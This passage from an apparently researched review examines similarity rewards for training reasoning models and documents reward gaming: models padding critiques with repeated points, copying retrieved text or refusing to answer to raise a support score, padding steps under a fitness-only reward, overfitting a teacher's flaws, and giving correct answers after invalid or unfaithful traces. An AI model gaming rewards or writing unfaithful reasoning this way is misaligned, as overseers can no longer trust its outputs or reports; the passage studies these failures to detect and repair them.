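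Two other results suggest that not just any extra source of partial credit would have produced SPEAR's gains. A rule-based reward that gives partial credit for format and answers, without using the teacher's reasoning, added only 0.2 to 0.5 points on average, compared with about 2 for SPEAR. In an experiment with Qwen3-4B, Li and colleagues deliberately used the wrong extractor for each subject, looking for verbs and objects in mathematics and for formulas in science. Accuracy fell below that of the outcome reward alone in five of six settings, by up to 2.5 points. Rewarding similarity to the teacher therefore seems to help only if the score compares something relevant, and can slightly reduce accuracy if it doesn't.

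The choice of alignment algorithm mattered in the medical study too. Gulluk and Gevaert replaced DTW with Needleman–Wunsch, which pairs sentences one to one and penalizes gaps, and then tried both together.

| Similarity reward | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.659 |
| Needleman–Wunsch | 0.672 |
| DTW | 0.689 |
| Both | 0.676 |

Adding Needleman–Wunsch to DTW lowered the mean by 0.013. The two algorithms compare the same sentences with the same references, but their results differ by 0.017, more than half of DTW's 0.030 gain. Either the benefit depends heavily on details such as how the score treats extra sentences, or the difference is noise and DTW's gain is less certain.

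TACReward's labels seem less critical. When Lee and colleagues trained with GSPO but removed the fixed list of 20 activities, the average across five benchmarks fell from 30.7 to 25.7. Without TACReward it was 17.2, so most of the gain doesn't depend on this particular list.

### Compared with copying and with learned graders

SPEAR's score depends on the teacher's reasoning, so it gives the student information that the outcome reward lacks. Fine-tuning on the same reasoning is therefore a useful second comparison. The table shows Li and colleagues' results for both students, with SPEAR's results given as a range across the three algorithms.

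| Student and test | Before training | Fine-tuning | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 67.10 | 73.54 | 77.71 to 81.05 |
| Llama, MATH | 26.80 | 30.40 | 30.60 to 33.60 |
| Llama, GPQA | 25.75 | 33.83 | 31.82 to 34.34 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 75.67 | 74.75 | 76.97 to 78.61 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 88.10 | 90.98 | 93.03 to 94.54 |
| Qwen, MATH | 67.40 | 70.20 | 73.80 to 74.80 |
| Qwen, GPQA | 35.35 | 41.41 | 40.91 to 42.93 |
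| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 83.95 | 80.90 | 86.39 to 88.36 |

Fine-tuning does about as well as SPEAR on the science questions, but worse elsewhere. On CommonsenseQA, it lowers both students' scores. Li and colleagues suggest that the teacher's explanations transfer scientific knowledge that a student is unlikely to discover by trial and error, since the student can often get the right option by guessing. They think the teacher's wording on everyday questions contains patterns that don't transfer well.

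The two methods can also work together. In a test with Qwen3-4B on MATH, fine-tuning on 30% of the training data before using SPEAR on the rest gave the best result. Accuracy declined with more fine-tuning. Li and colleagues say this is probably because too much copying makes the student's attempts less varied, and reinforcement learning needs that variety.

They also compared SPEAR with two models trained to grade reasoning steps: a 7-billion-parameter model that specializes in mathematics and an 8-billion-parameter model that covers several subjects. The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy, averaged over the three algorithms.

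| Reward | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 72.1 | 39.1 |
| Mathematics grader | 74.7 | 38.6 |
| Multi-subject grader | 74.1 | 41.4 |
| SPEAR | 74.3 | 41.9 |

SPEAR's results may be the best argument for a similarity reward. It uses a few text rules and an alignment algorithm, yet it did about as well as networks with billions of parameters. It also did better on science than the grader that specializes in mathematics, but its lead over the multi-subject grader on GPQA is only 0.5 points, or one question.

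Small gaps on MATH are also hard to interpret because none of the graders' six MATH scores can be an average of three runs on 500 questions. A score of 74.30%, for instance, would require 1,114.5 right answers out of 1,500. The graders' scores must come from a different number of runs or questions, or from another calculation. The comparison also covers only accuracy after training, so it doesn't show that SPEAR recognizes an invalid step as well as a grader does.

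Li and colleagues also applied the extractor for everyday questions to open-ended requests from AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model picks the better of two responses. Adding SPEAR raised Qwen3-4B's win rate by 1.1 to 1.7 points. A judge model may prefer responses that sound more like a stronger model's, so this result is weaker evidence about reasoning than the accuracy scores.

### References with steps missing

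The medical references show how unsupported reasoning can become the standard for a similarity reward. DeepSeek-R1 checked the steps, but it processes only text. It can reject a sentence that conflicts with medical knowledge or the known answer, but it can't check whether a scan shows a gallbladder.

In one example from Gulluk and Gevaert, the question is whether an abdominal scan contains a kidney, and the correct answer is no. The reference lists the organs in view, adds that kidneys are typically "slightly inferior to the liver and stomach", and then answers no. It leaves out the step that would justify this answer, which is that the scan lies above the kidneys or that no kidney is visible.

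Another question is whether a microscope image shows liver tissue. The reference answer is yes. According to its reasoning, liver cells and the liver's typical structure "would suggest the presence of liver tissue", but it doesn't report any liver cells. The evidence it cites as a strong indicator is inflammation in a framework "resembling liver tissue", which assumes the answer.

In a third example, the reference describes the lower part of the right lung as displaced, then gives "right upper lobe herniation" as the answer because the other options fit less well. These three examples are among nine sample references picked for the paper, so they don't show how common such gaps are in the full dataset.

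The search kept all three references because they reach the correct answer. On a yes-or-no question, a chain of true but irrelevant observations has an even chance of ending on the right answer. A student that copied the kidney reference would get the full DTW reward and the full answer reward. One that also added the missing observation would normally get slightly less because of the extra sentence.

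### Weaker teachers

Lee and colleagues argue that a reference doesn't have to be correct, as long as the teacher reasons more maturely than the student. They say rewarding similarity to the teacher discourages disorganized reasoning early in training, while the outcome reward still steers the student toward right answers. But the outcome reward can't steer the student when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong.

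They tested the argument by replacing DeepSeek-R1 with three smaller teachers. The table gives each teacher's accuracy on DeepMath-103k, followed by the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained with that teacher's references.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Korean entrance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.2 | 49.8 | 19.7 | 20.6 | 30.0 |
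| 70 billion parameters | 86.0 | 45.8 | 19.1 | 18.4 | 30.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 68.0 | 44.8 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 26.7 |
| 14 billion parameters | 67.8 | 44.2 | 15.4 | 17.3 | 23.3 |

Lee and colleagues call the decline in the student's score marginal on most benchmarks. The decline is small in points compared with the drop in the teacher's accuracy, but switching from DeepSeek-R1 to the smallest teacher causes a relative decline of 11% on MATH-500, 16% on OlympiadBench and 22% on Minerva Math.

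The comparison also lacks a run without TACReward. If the reward contributed little in this setup, a worse teacher could not lower the scores much. All the trained students in this table also score far below the untrained model of the same name, which gets 69.4 on MATH-500 and 40.0 on OlympiadBench elsewhere in the paper. Either the tests used different settings or the training made the model much worse.

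The three smaller teachers, all Llama or Qwen models, also learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so they probably solve problems in a similar order even when they make more mistakes. A teacher with a different style would be a harder test.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the structure of the teacher's reasoning is what matters, and that it "remains informative even when the teacher's final answer is wrong". If the result holds, a drawback is that the reward can hardly depend on whether that structure leads to a true conclusion.

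### A wrong step with the right answer

SPEAR's chemistry example shows what this kind of reward can miss within a single solution. The question asks how many carbon atoms the product has after three reactions, starting from cinnamaldehyde, which has nine. The first reaction adds one carbon, the second leaves the number unchanged and the third adds another, so the correct answer is 11.

The student describes the first two reactions correctly, but writes that the third reagent "removes a methylene unit". A methylene unit contains one carbon atom, so the steps as written give 9 + 1 − 1 = 9, but the student answers 11. Either "removes" is a slip, or the student reached 11 through steps it didn't write down. In the second case, the trace is unfaithful as well as invalid.

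The right answer earns 1 point and the similarity score is 0.67, so the total reward is 1 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 1.33 out of a possible 1.5. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage over the outcome reward, because SPEAR lowers the reward for the third step.

But SPEAR would give the same reward if the student had correctly written the opposite, "adds a methylene unit". The extracted unit would be "add methylene unit", which doesn't match the teacher's "add carbon unit", so the score would again be 0.67 and the total 1.33.

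A similarity score could still be higher on average for good reasoning. Lee and colleagues found a separation between correct and incorrect solutions on DeepMath-103k, which is some evidence of this. In a statistical test for each of the four models, the probability of so clear a separation arising by chance was below one in ten billion.

Such a small probability shows that the difference exists, but not that it is large, because even a slight difference becomes statistically clear with enough solutions. The difference may also reflect how hard the problems are. Easy problems tend to have short, standard solutions that most models get right and write in much the same way, while hard problems allow more detours and mistakes. Pooling easy and hard problems would therefore make correct solutions look closer to the teacher's even if the score didn't differ between good and bad solutions to the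 same problem.

GRPO and GSPO need that ability because they compare rollouts for the same question. A more relevant test would pair a right and a wrong solution to the same problem and count how often the right one scores higher. A test of validity would need pairs in which both solutions reach the right answer but only one has sound steps. The chemistry case would be such a pair, and SPEAR would give both solutions the same score.

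### Whether the reasoning is valid and affects the answer

All three studies measure accuracy by final answers. Gulluk and Gevaert also report several measures of text similarity, but again only for the answers. Lee and colleagues show that their students' TACReward scores rise during training, so the students learned to earn the reward. The competition solution with a fitness of 0.78 and a reward of 0.32 came from a model trained without TACReward. On the same problem, a model trained with TACReward got a reward of 0.60. Its solution covers less of the teacher's sequence, with a fitness of 0.54, but its reward is higher because its precision is 0.67 instead of 0.20.

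Li and colleagues give examples of solutions from before and after training. In one, the student has to convert numbers from other bases. Before training, it converts the binary number 11 to 2 and gets 55. After training, it converts the number to 3 and gets the right answer, 39, in lines almost identical to the teacher's. That solution is valid, but a few selected examples can't show whether valid solutions became more common.

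None of the three studies counts valid steps before and after training. Someone would have to check each step without knowing which reward the student had trained on. The comparison should also treat solutions with right answers separately, because otherwise a student that only gets more questions right could appear to reason better on the questions it already got right.

Another missing control would pair each training question with the reference for a different question. If accuracy still rose by two or three points, the references' content could not explain the gain. SPEAR's test with the wrong extractors is the closest to this control, and its mostly negative result weakly suggests that the content matters.

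The studies also don't test whether the student model's answer depends on its reasoning. If it doesn't, any gain in accuracy must have a cause other than better reasoning. Wang's student project at Stanford, *Reward Design for Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Navigation Policies*, encountered this problem in automated driving. Wang trained a 4-billion-parameter model that takes a camera image, writes a short piece of reasoning and predicts the car's path over the next six seconds.

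One reward was based on how much the model's predicted path improved when it reasoned first. Two others were based on how much the reasoning raised the probability of the recorded path. None of them compared the reasoning with a reference rationale. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths on 2,000 held-out scenes from the United States.

| Reward | Average error in meters |
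|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.33 |
| Accuracy of the path | 6.08 |
| Improvement due to reasoning | 6.10 |
| Probability of the path, within a tolerance | 6.37 |
| Probability of the path, from an added network | 6.40 |

Rewarding useful reasoning was no better than rewarding accuracy directly. The results differed by 0.02 meters, far less than the standard error of about 0.10, and the two rewards ranked in the opposite order on scenes from Germany.

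This is weak evidence against such rewards. Each run covered only 11% of the training data, used a single random seed and barely changed the model. The two probability rewards were also faulty. One relied on an added network that was trained on examples without reasoning, and the network's error rose from 6.5 to 31 meters when the model reasoned first. The other counted only predictions within 10 centimeters, which was too strict to be informative. Wang concludes that the experiments neither confirm nor refute the original idea.

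On 336 scenes where the starting model gave a complete path both with and without reasoning, its average error was almost identical, at 6.840 meters with reasoning and 6.841 without. An initial comparison had shown an error two meters higher with reasoning. Without reasoning, the model often stopped before the end of the path, and the program scored only the part it had predicted, which is easier to get right.

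The reasoning made up only about 5% of the text the model processed, and the model had learned from its training data to choose a maneuver rather than work out distances. Wang therefore recommends changing the reasoning before the reward, by training the model on examples of careful reasoning about the geometry of the path.

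## Gaming observed during training

Researchers mostly report gaming briefly, in an appendix or an ablation (a training run that removes one part of a method), to explain why they changed a reward. The cases below show that models do exploit such rewards, but nobody has counted how often, and failed runs that never led to a paper go unreported. Several cases involve rewards closely related to reasoning similarity rather than reasoning similarity itself.

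### Summaries scored by word overlap

The problem predates reasoning models. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher trained a network to summarize news articles, using ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L measures the longest common subsequence of words between the model's summary and a human-written one. Li and colleagues later used much the same score on formulas. Human raters then judged summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

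| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying human summaries | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training with the reward raised ROUGE-L by 3.6 points but produced the least readable summaries of the three. Many ended in short, truncated sentences. The problem was visible only in the human ratings, because the automatic score had improved.

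Continuing to train the network on the human summaries while also rewarding it for ROUGE-L fixed the problem in this evaluation. Readability ended slightly higher than with training on the summaries alone, though the network lost more than half of the gain in ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L was as easy to exploit as before, and the extra training only limited how much the network exploited it.

### Critiques that match a person's

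In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge which of two responses is better. Each model writes a critique of both responses and then picks one. Because it can often guess the right pick, they also rewarded critiques that resemble a person's. Another language model lists the points in the model's critique and the person's, and measures how well they match.

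The first reward was recall, the share of the person's points that the model also makes. Extra points cannot lower recall, so the model learned to write far too many. Its training reward rose while its benchmark scores fell.

Recall had looked like a good choice in a test on 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. With Gemini 2.5 Pro comparing all the points, recall agreed with 46 of the 49 labels, more than any other measure they tried. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, agreed with 42. But the critiques came from models that had not trained on the score, so the test could not show what a model would write once it was trained to increase recall.

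They switched to F1, which penalizes surplus points, and the final method pays a bonus only when F1 is above 0.5.

In longer runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its responses became extremely long. Wang and colleagues tracked the process and outcome rewards separately, so they could see the process reward rise while the outcome reward fell.

They do not explain why repetition raised the score. The scoring model may have counted every copy as another match. Suppose the person made two points, and the model made one of them plus three others. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the model writes the matching point five times and each copy counts, precision rises to 5/8 and F1 to 0.56, which is enough for the bonus.

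To fix this, they told the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. They do not say how often the model repeated itself afterwards, but indirect evidence suggests that the fix worked. On all seven benchmarks, their finished 7-billion-parameter model, which trained for 1,200 steps, did better than one trained on the outcome reward alone, averaging 63.4% compared with 61.6%. (The paper gives 64.8%, but the seven scores average 63.4%.) Its critiques also contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the other model. A model that mostly repeated itself would be unlikely to achieve either result.

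A reward can also become less accurate as the model changes. Most of the training questions had no human critique, so Wang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for those questions. When they froze this network, its agreement with the similarity score declined during training because the model's critiques no longer resembled the ones the network had learned from. Updating the network at every step kept the agreement high.

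### Fitness and precision on their own

Lee and colleagues deliberately tested for this kind of distortion. TACReward combines fitness, which falls when the student leaves out the teacher's steps, with precision, which falls when the student's process allows steps the teacher doesn't take. The researchers predicted that a model would write as many steps as possible if rewarded for fitness alone, and few if rewarded for precision alone. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 240 steps with each of these two rewards.

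As predicted, rewarding fitness alone produced longer traces and rewarding precision alone produced shorter ones. Combining the two kept the length in between. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

| Similarity reward | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 30.9 | 30.5 | 24.3 |
| Precision only | 35.7 | 35.7 | 26.7 |
| Both | 37.1 | 38.2 | 30.7 |

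Fitness behaves like recall in the critique study, since adding surplus steps lowers the score little or not at all. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on fitness alone scored below the 33.3 it had achieved before training. The lower accuracy suggests that most of the extra steps weren't useful checks.

Even so, each half of the reward alone produced a higher average than the run without TACReward, which scored an unusually poor 17.2. A reward can therefore distort a model's behavior without making its accuracy look bad. Someone who had tried only the fitness half might have reported a 7-point gain and missed the padding.

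### Copying the source, then refusing to answer

In the most detailed study of gaming here, *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions using retrieved passages. The reward is the share of sentences that a checking model judges the passages to support. Text that stays close to the passages tends to earn more, although they are not a reference rationale.

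Before training, on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words but only 4.2% of those it copied. Copying a sentence instead of writing one in its own words therefore raises the model's expected reward, even if the sentences it writes itself become no more reliable.

The next table shows how training changed this model. A sentence counts as empty if the checker accepts it given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The column for empty sentences gives their share of the supported sentences that the model wrote itself. The last column gives the percentage of expected facts that appear in the answers.

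| Training | Reward | Words copied (%) | Answer length in words | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Expected facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

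With the support reward alone, the model copied most of its text and wrote very little. The penalty for drifting held the amount of copying near its original level, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. When Pham and colleagues set the penalty for copying just high enough that a copied sentence would earn no more than an original one, the model declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions.

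Another experiment used preference training, which shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to favor the better-supported one. Copying rose from 38.8% to 44.9% of words even when the two answers in every pair contained almost equal amounts of copying.

Llama-3.1-8B learned a different strategy. It copied only 4.6% of its words, and its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8, but its answers contained 0.5% of the expected facts.

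A second checker, which played no part in training, accepted 99.8% of the sentences this model wrote itself, up from 83.0% before training, so the run succeeded by that measure. Pham and colleagues detected the gaming because they also measured copying, length, refusals and facts. Gaming goes undetected when it raises every score a study reports. For example, if a student learned to pad its solutions with the steps its teacher uses most often while also getting more answers right, a study that measured only similarity and accuracy would record an improvement in both.

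Their repair changes the reward and the way GRPO applies it. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- Fewer than half of its words belong to runs of five or more words copied from the passages.
- The checker does not accept it from the question alone.
- The checker accepts it from the passages.

The algorithm then compares each sentence with all the other sentences sampled for the same question, instead of comparing whole answers. Ordinary GRPO assigns a single advantage to each answer, which barely distinguishes good sentences from bad ones. In the starting models' answers, it would have raised the probability of 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the original, informative and supported ones, counting only sentences whose probability it would have changed.

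The repair worked when Pham and colleagues trained four models and tested each on five sets of questions. In all 20 combinations, training reduced the share of the models' own sentences that lacked support, with a median reduction of 38%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals did not increase in any combination. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, refusals fell to 0.2%, and the answers contained 44.9% of the expected facts, about as many as before training. Human annotators checked Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 250 questions and found that the share of unsupported sentences had fallen from 33.2% to 24.8%.

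The copying test was necessary for this result. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B copied an average of 28.1% of its words across the five sets. Training with the test lowered this to 22.2%, but when Pham and colleagues removed the test, training raised it to 33.3%.

A close paraphrase still passes the copying test because the test compares strings, although the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the starting models in 17 of the 20 combinations. Refusing to answer now gets no reward, so the trained models refuse less often even when the passages don't contain the answer. In those cases, a judge model preferred the starting model's refusal.

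### A redundant lookup

Comparison with a reference can also prevent gaming. *STAR* (Ni, Pu and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to call software tools, such as an airport database. In one example, the model has already looked up San Francisco airport (SFO) earlier in the conversation. When the user asks for the airport's international code and number of runways, the model looks it up again instead of answering.

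SWiRL, an existing reward that scores each step of a task, gives this call a perfect 1.0 because the call, judged by itself, is a valid response to the question. The similarity reward of Ni and colleagues gives it 0.0 because the reference at this point is a direct answer.

This single example doesn't show how often models make redundant calls, or whether training with SWiRL makes them more common. Models trained with the similarity reward scored higher than those trained with SWiRL, 53.0 to 40.3 on one benchmark and 51.7 to 51.1 on another. But these benchmarks cover tool use in general, so the gap may have little to do with redundancy.

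The repair scores direct answers with ROUGE-L, so it has the usual weakness of word-overlap metrics, which can rate a wrong answer above a correct one. The reference answer here is "The ICAO code for SFO is KSFO, and it has 4 runways." A copy with only the 4 changed to a 3 scores 0.92, while the correct answer "KSFO, with 4 runways" scores 0.38.

### Closer to the teacher, further from the truth

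A student can also overfit to its teacher's flaws. This is hard to detect in ordinary training because there is usually no perfect model to compare the student with. Daniil Tiapkin and colleagues created one for *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (2025).

The researchers used three models, called the oracle, the teacher and the student. The probabilities the oracle assigns to a text are correct by definition. The teacher learns from the oracle's outputs and becomes an imperfect copy. The student learns only from the teacher, by matching the probabilities the teacher gives to each token. The researchers can then measure the student's distance from both other models throughout training.

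When the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of texts, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking. It began at the same point that training departed from the smooth power-law curve it had otherwise followed. Developers who have no oracle may be able to use that departure to detect teacher hacking.

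The most effective remedy was to generate new texts during training instead of reusing the same ones. When the data had to stay fixed, more varied prompts and several responses to each prompt helped. The researchers conclude that data diversity is the main factor.

It is unclear how far this applies to similarity rewards. A student trained with GRPO generates new rollouts throughout training, which resembles the successful remedy. But the reward compares them with a fixed reference, usually one per question, and Deng and colleagues had only 1,000 questions. The student also gets a single score per rollout instead of a target probability for every token, so it gets much less information about the teacher's flaws. An experiment with an oracle and a similarity reward could settle the question, but none of the studies covered so far includes one.

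### A keyword reward without visible harm

Some rewards look very easy to game but cause no obvious damage. *ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained models to divide their output into labelled sections. Before solving a problem, the model restates it, lists the known facts and writes a plan. The reward gives equal weight to a correct answer, the right section labels, a well-calibrated statement of confidence and references to the earlier sections.

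The last part is a keyword search that gives the model a third of the credit for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appears in its main reasoning. The model could earn the full third for "plan" by writing "according to the plan" and then ignoring the plan.

The models learned to mention the sections. The table shows the 1.7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME 2024 before and after training with the reward. For the last two columns, another language model, QwQ-32B, judged whether the reasoning actually followed each section.

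| Section | Mentioned before (%) | Mentioned after (%) | Followed before (%) | Followed after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 7.2 | 93.7 | 98 | 98 |
| Facts | 16.1 | 86.4 | 99 | 99 |
| Plan | 31.5 | 81.9 | 95 | 94 |

Sun and colleagues used the judge to measure faithfulness rather than to look for gaming, but its ratings could also have revealed whether the model had started citing its plan and then abandoning it. The results showed no such change, and on GPQA the share of solutions that followed the plan rose from 94% to 96%.

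The judge also found almost no improvement, because the reasoning already followed the sections nearly every time. The keyword reward therefore made the links between sections more explicit but had no clear effect on whether the model followed the sections. The explicit links may still help readers navigate a solution.

The result depends on how well QwQ-32B distinguishes solutions that follow the plan from those that only claim to. If phrases such as "according to the plan" influence its judgments, they could hide a real decline in plan-following. Removing those phrases before judging the solutions would test for this.

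## Experiments on whether a trace can look right and be invalid

Checking a trace written in ordinary language takes a person or another model, and both make mistakes. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training models to find paths through mazes, where a program can check every step of a trace.

### Mazes with traces that a program can check

Each maze is a 30-by-30 grid with walls, a start and a goal. The reference trace is the log of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It always explores the open cell with the lowest value of

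f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The log gets a new line whenever a cell joins either list. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the line "create 2 3 c1 c2" adds the cell (2, 3) to the open list, one step from the start and at least two from the goal.

The checking program replays a model's trace line by line. It rejects the whole trace if even one line enters a wall, adds a cell that isn't next to the one just explored, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer.

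Valmeekam and colleagues trained two models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes with correct logs and paths. One model's mazes had no loops, and the other's were cave-like, with loops. On new mazes of the kind each had trained on, 97.7% of the first model's correct answers came with a valid trace, compared with 81.1% of the second model's. A correct answer was therefore a good but imperfect sign of valid reasoning on familiar loop-free mazes.

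The connection between valid traces and correct answers weakened on harder mazes. In another run, the model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of correct answers came with a valid trace. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, that share fell to 51.8%, and accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%.

Some answers also didn't match the trace. Across five test sets, about half of the first model's traces followed every rule and reached the goal. After one in six of these, the model answered with a different path from the one it had just found, which makes the trace unfaithful even though every step is legal.

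### Traces that belong to another maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then gave each training maze the trace of a different maze, while keeping the correct path as the answer. The swapped traces have the right format and describe a real search, but are unrelated to the question. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 loop-free mazes with the traces written as English sentences.

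The table gives the percentage of mazes solved. Of the five test sets, only the last two have mazes with loops. Each set is named after the program that generated its mazes.

| Model and training | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, loop-free mazes, answers only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Small, loop-free mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
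| Small, loop-free mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Small, caves, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Small, caves, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, answers only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

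The small models trained on swapped traces wrote no valid traces, yet they usually solved more mazes than the models trained on correct ones. For the cave mazes, a second pair of models with different random starting weights gave the same ranking on all five test sets. Small models trained only on the answers did very badly, so the traces helped, but not by describing the maze. They may have just given the network more computation before it answered. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a trace can work like an addition to the prompt, improving the answer even if it means nothing to a reader.

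The pretrained model gave a different result. Training on correct traces led to higher accuracy than training on swapped ones on all five test sets, by 22.7 points on DFS mazes. On four of the five, swapped traces also led to lower accuracy than training on answers alone. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the others, because training on swapped traces still raised accuracy far above the original model's, which was 1.3% on the Wilson mazes. But training on answers alone raised accuracy just as much, so the irrelevant traces apparently contributed nothing. The researchers also note that Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems before.

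Researchers almost always apply similarity rewards to pretrained models, so Qwen3-8B is the closer comparison. The three studies of step alignment lacked swapping as a control, although here the models copied the traces instead of being rewarded for resembling them. The result of this control can evidently differ between models.

With 50,000 training mazes, accuracy fell when a small share of the traces were swapped with those from other mazes. It rose again as the share approached 100%, until it matched or exceeded the accuracy with correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues take this as a sign that consistency matters more than correctness. If so, having some irrelevant references may be worse for a student than having only irrelevant ones.

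### More right answers with fewer valid traces

Valmeekam and colleagues continued training the small models with GRPO and an outcome reward. Both models had started with correct traces. The next table combines their accuracy and trace-validity figures to show the percentage of all mazes that each model solved, averaged over the five test sets, and the percentage that it solved with a valid trace.

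| GRPO checkpoint | Loop-free model, solved | Solved with a valid trace | Cave model, solved | Solved with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 44.7 | 38.7 |
| 70 | 48.1 | 46.4 | 60.8 | 41.1 |
| 140 | 48.7 | 47.2 | 68.1 | 32.4 |

The loop-free model solved more mazes and its traces stayed valid. The cave model's accuracy rose by 23 points, but by the end more than half of its correct answers followed an invalid trace. Between the second and third checkpoints, the share of mazes it solved rose by 7 points, while the share it solved with a valid trace fell by 9. Its most common new error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list, which suggests that it had begun to skip parts of the search.

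An outcome reward cannot prevent invalid traces because it does not score the trace. A similarity reward with the A\* log as its reference might have prevented them, but the experiment did not include one. A maze log is an unusually good reference because A\* follows fixed rules and the log contains no errors.

### Random digits and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, and repeated the training with damaged copies. Some copies had altered content, such as random digits. Others had steps shuffled, deleted or replaced with steps from other problems. The table gives the average score on four mathematics benchmarks.

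| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| No "wait", "but" or similar phrases | 63.0 |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| 33% of steps from other problems | 63.7 |
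| 67% of steps from other problems | 52.0 |
| All steps from other problems | 44.5 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5 |

(The paper gives the starting model an average of 56.7, but its four scores average 54.2.)

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its individual steps has little effect. Their comparison with wrong answers partly supports this. Training only on solutions with wrong answers produced about three quarters of the gain from training on correct ones, and most of the remaining difference comes from three AIME questions. However, QwQ's failed solutions probably contain many correct steps, as did the failed solutions in the studies of step correctness described earlier.

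The results with random digits are less convincing. The model lost nearly all its ability when every digit was random, far more than when every step was shuffled. The drop came suddenly between 70% and 100% randomization, possibly because the correct digit stops being the most likely one. If each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9, the original still appears 37% of the time and each of the other nine appears 7% of the time, so a model that learns the most probable digit still learns the right one. At 100%, all ten digits are equally likely, so the model can't learn which one is right.

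Random errors of this kind are easier to ignore than a teacher's errors, which tend to repeat. If a teacher always multiplies base by height to get the area of a triangle, its most common answer is wrong.

"Structure" here also includes logical order, not just appearance. Moving a calculation ahead of the value it depends on makes the argument invalid, even if each sentence is true. Student models trained on the damaged data wrote traces that looked like reasoning but were incoherent. With training on fully shuffled steps, more than 92% of responses began with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Models trained on traces with inserted steps wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

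Deleting two thirds of the steps gave the clearest separation between style and accuracy. The student used 45 times as many of these phrases as the starting model and wrote responses nine times as long, but its average score was 53.5, slightly below the starting model's. Counting signs of reflection would have shown a large improvement.

### Two readings of the damaged traces

A student may learn mainly the form of good reasoning from a teacher, such as when to split up a problem, check a result or abandon an approach. It could also learn this from references with wrong numbers, so a similarity reward might work despite the teacher's mistakes. Lee and colleagues' experiment with weaker teachers is consistent with this explanation.

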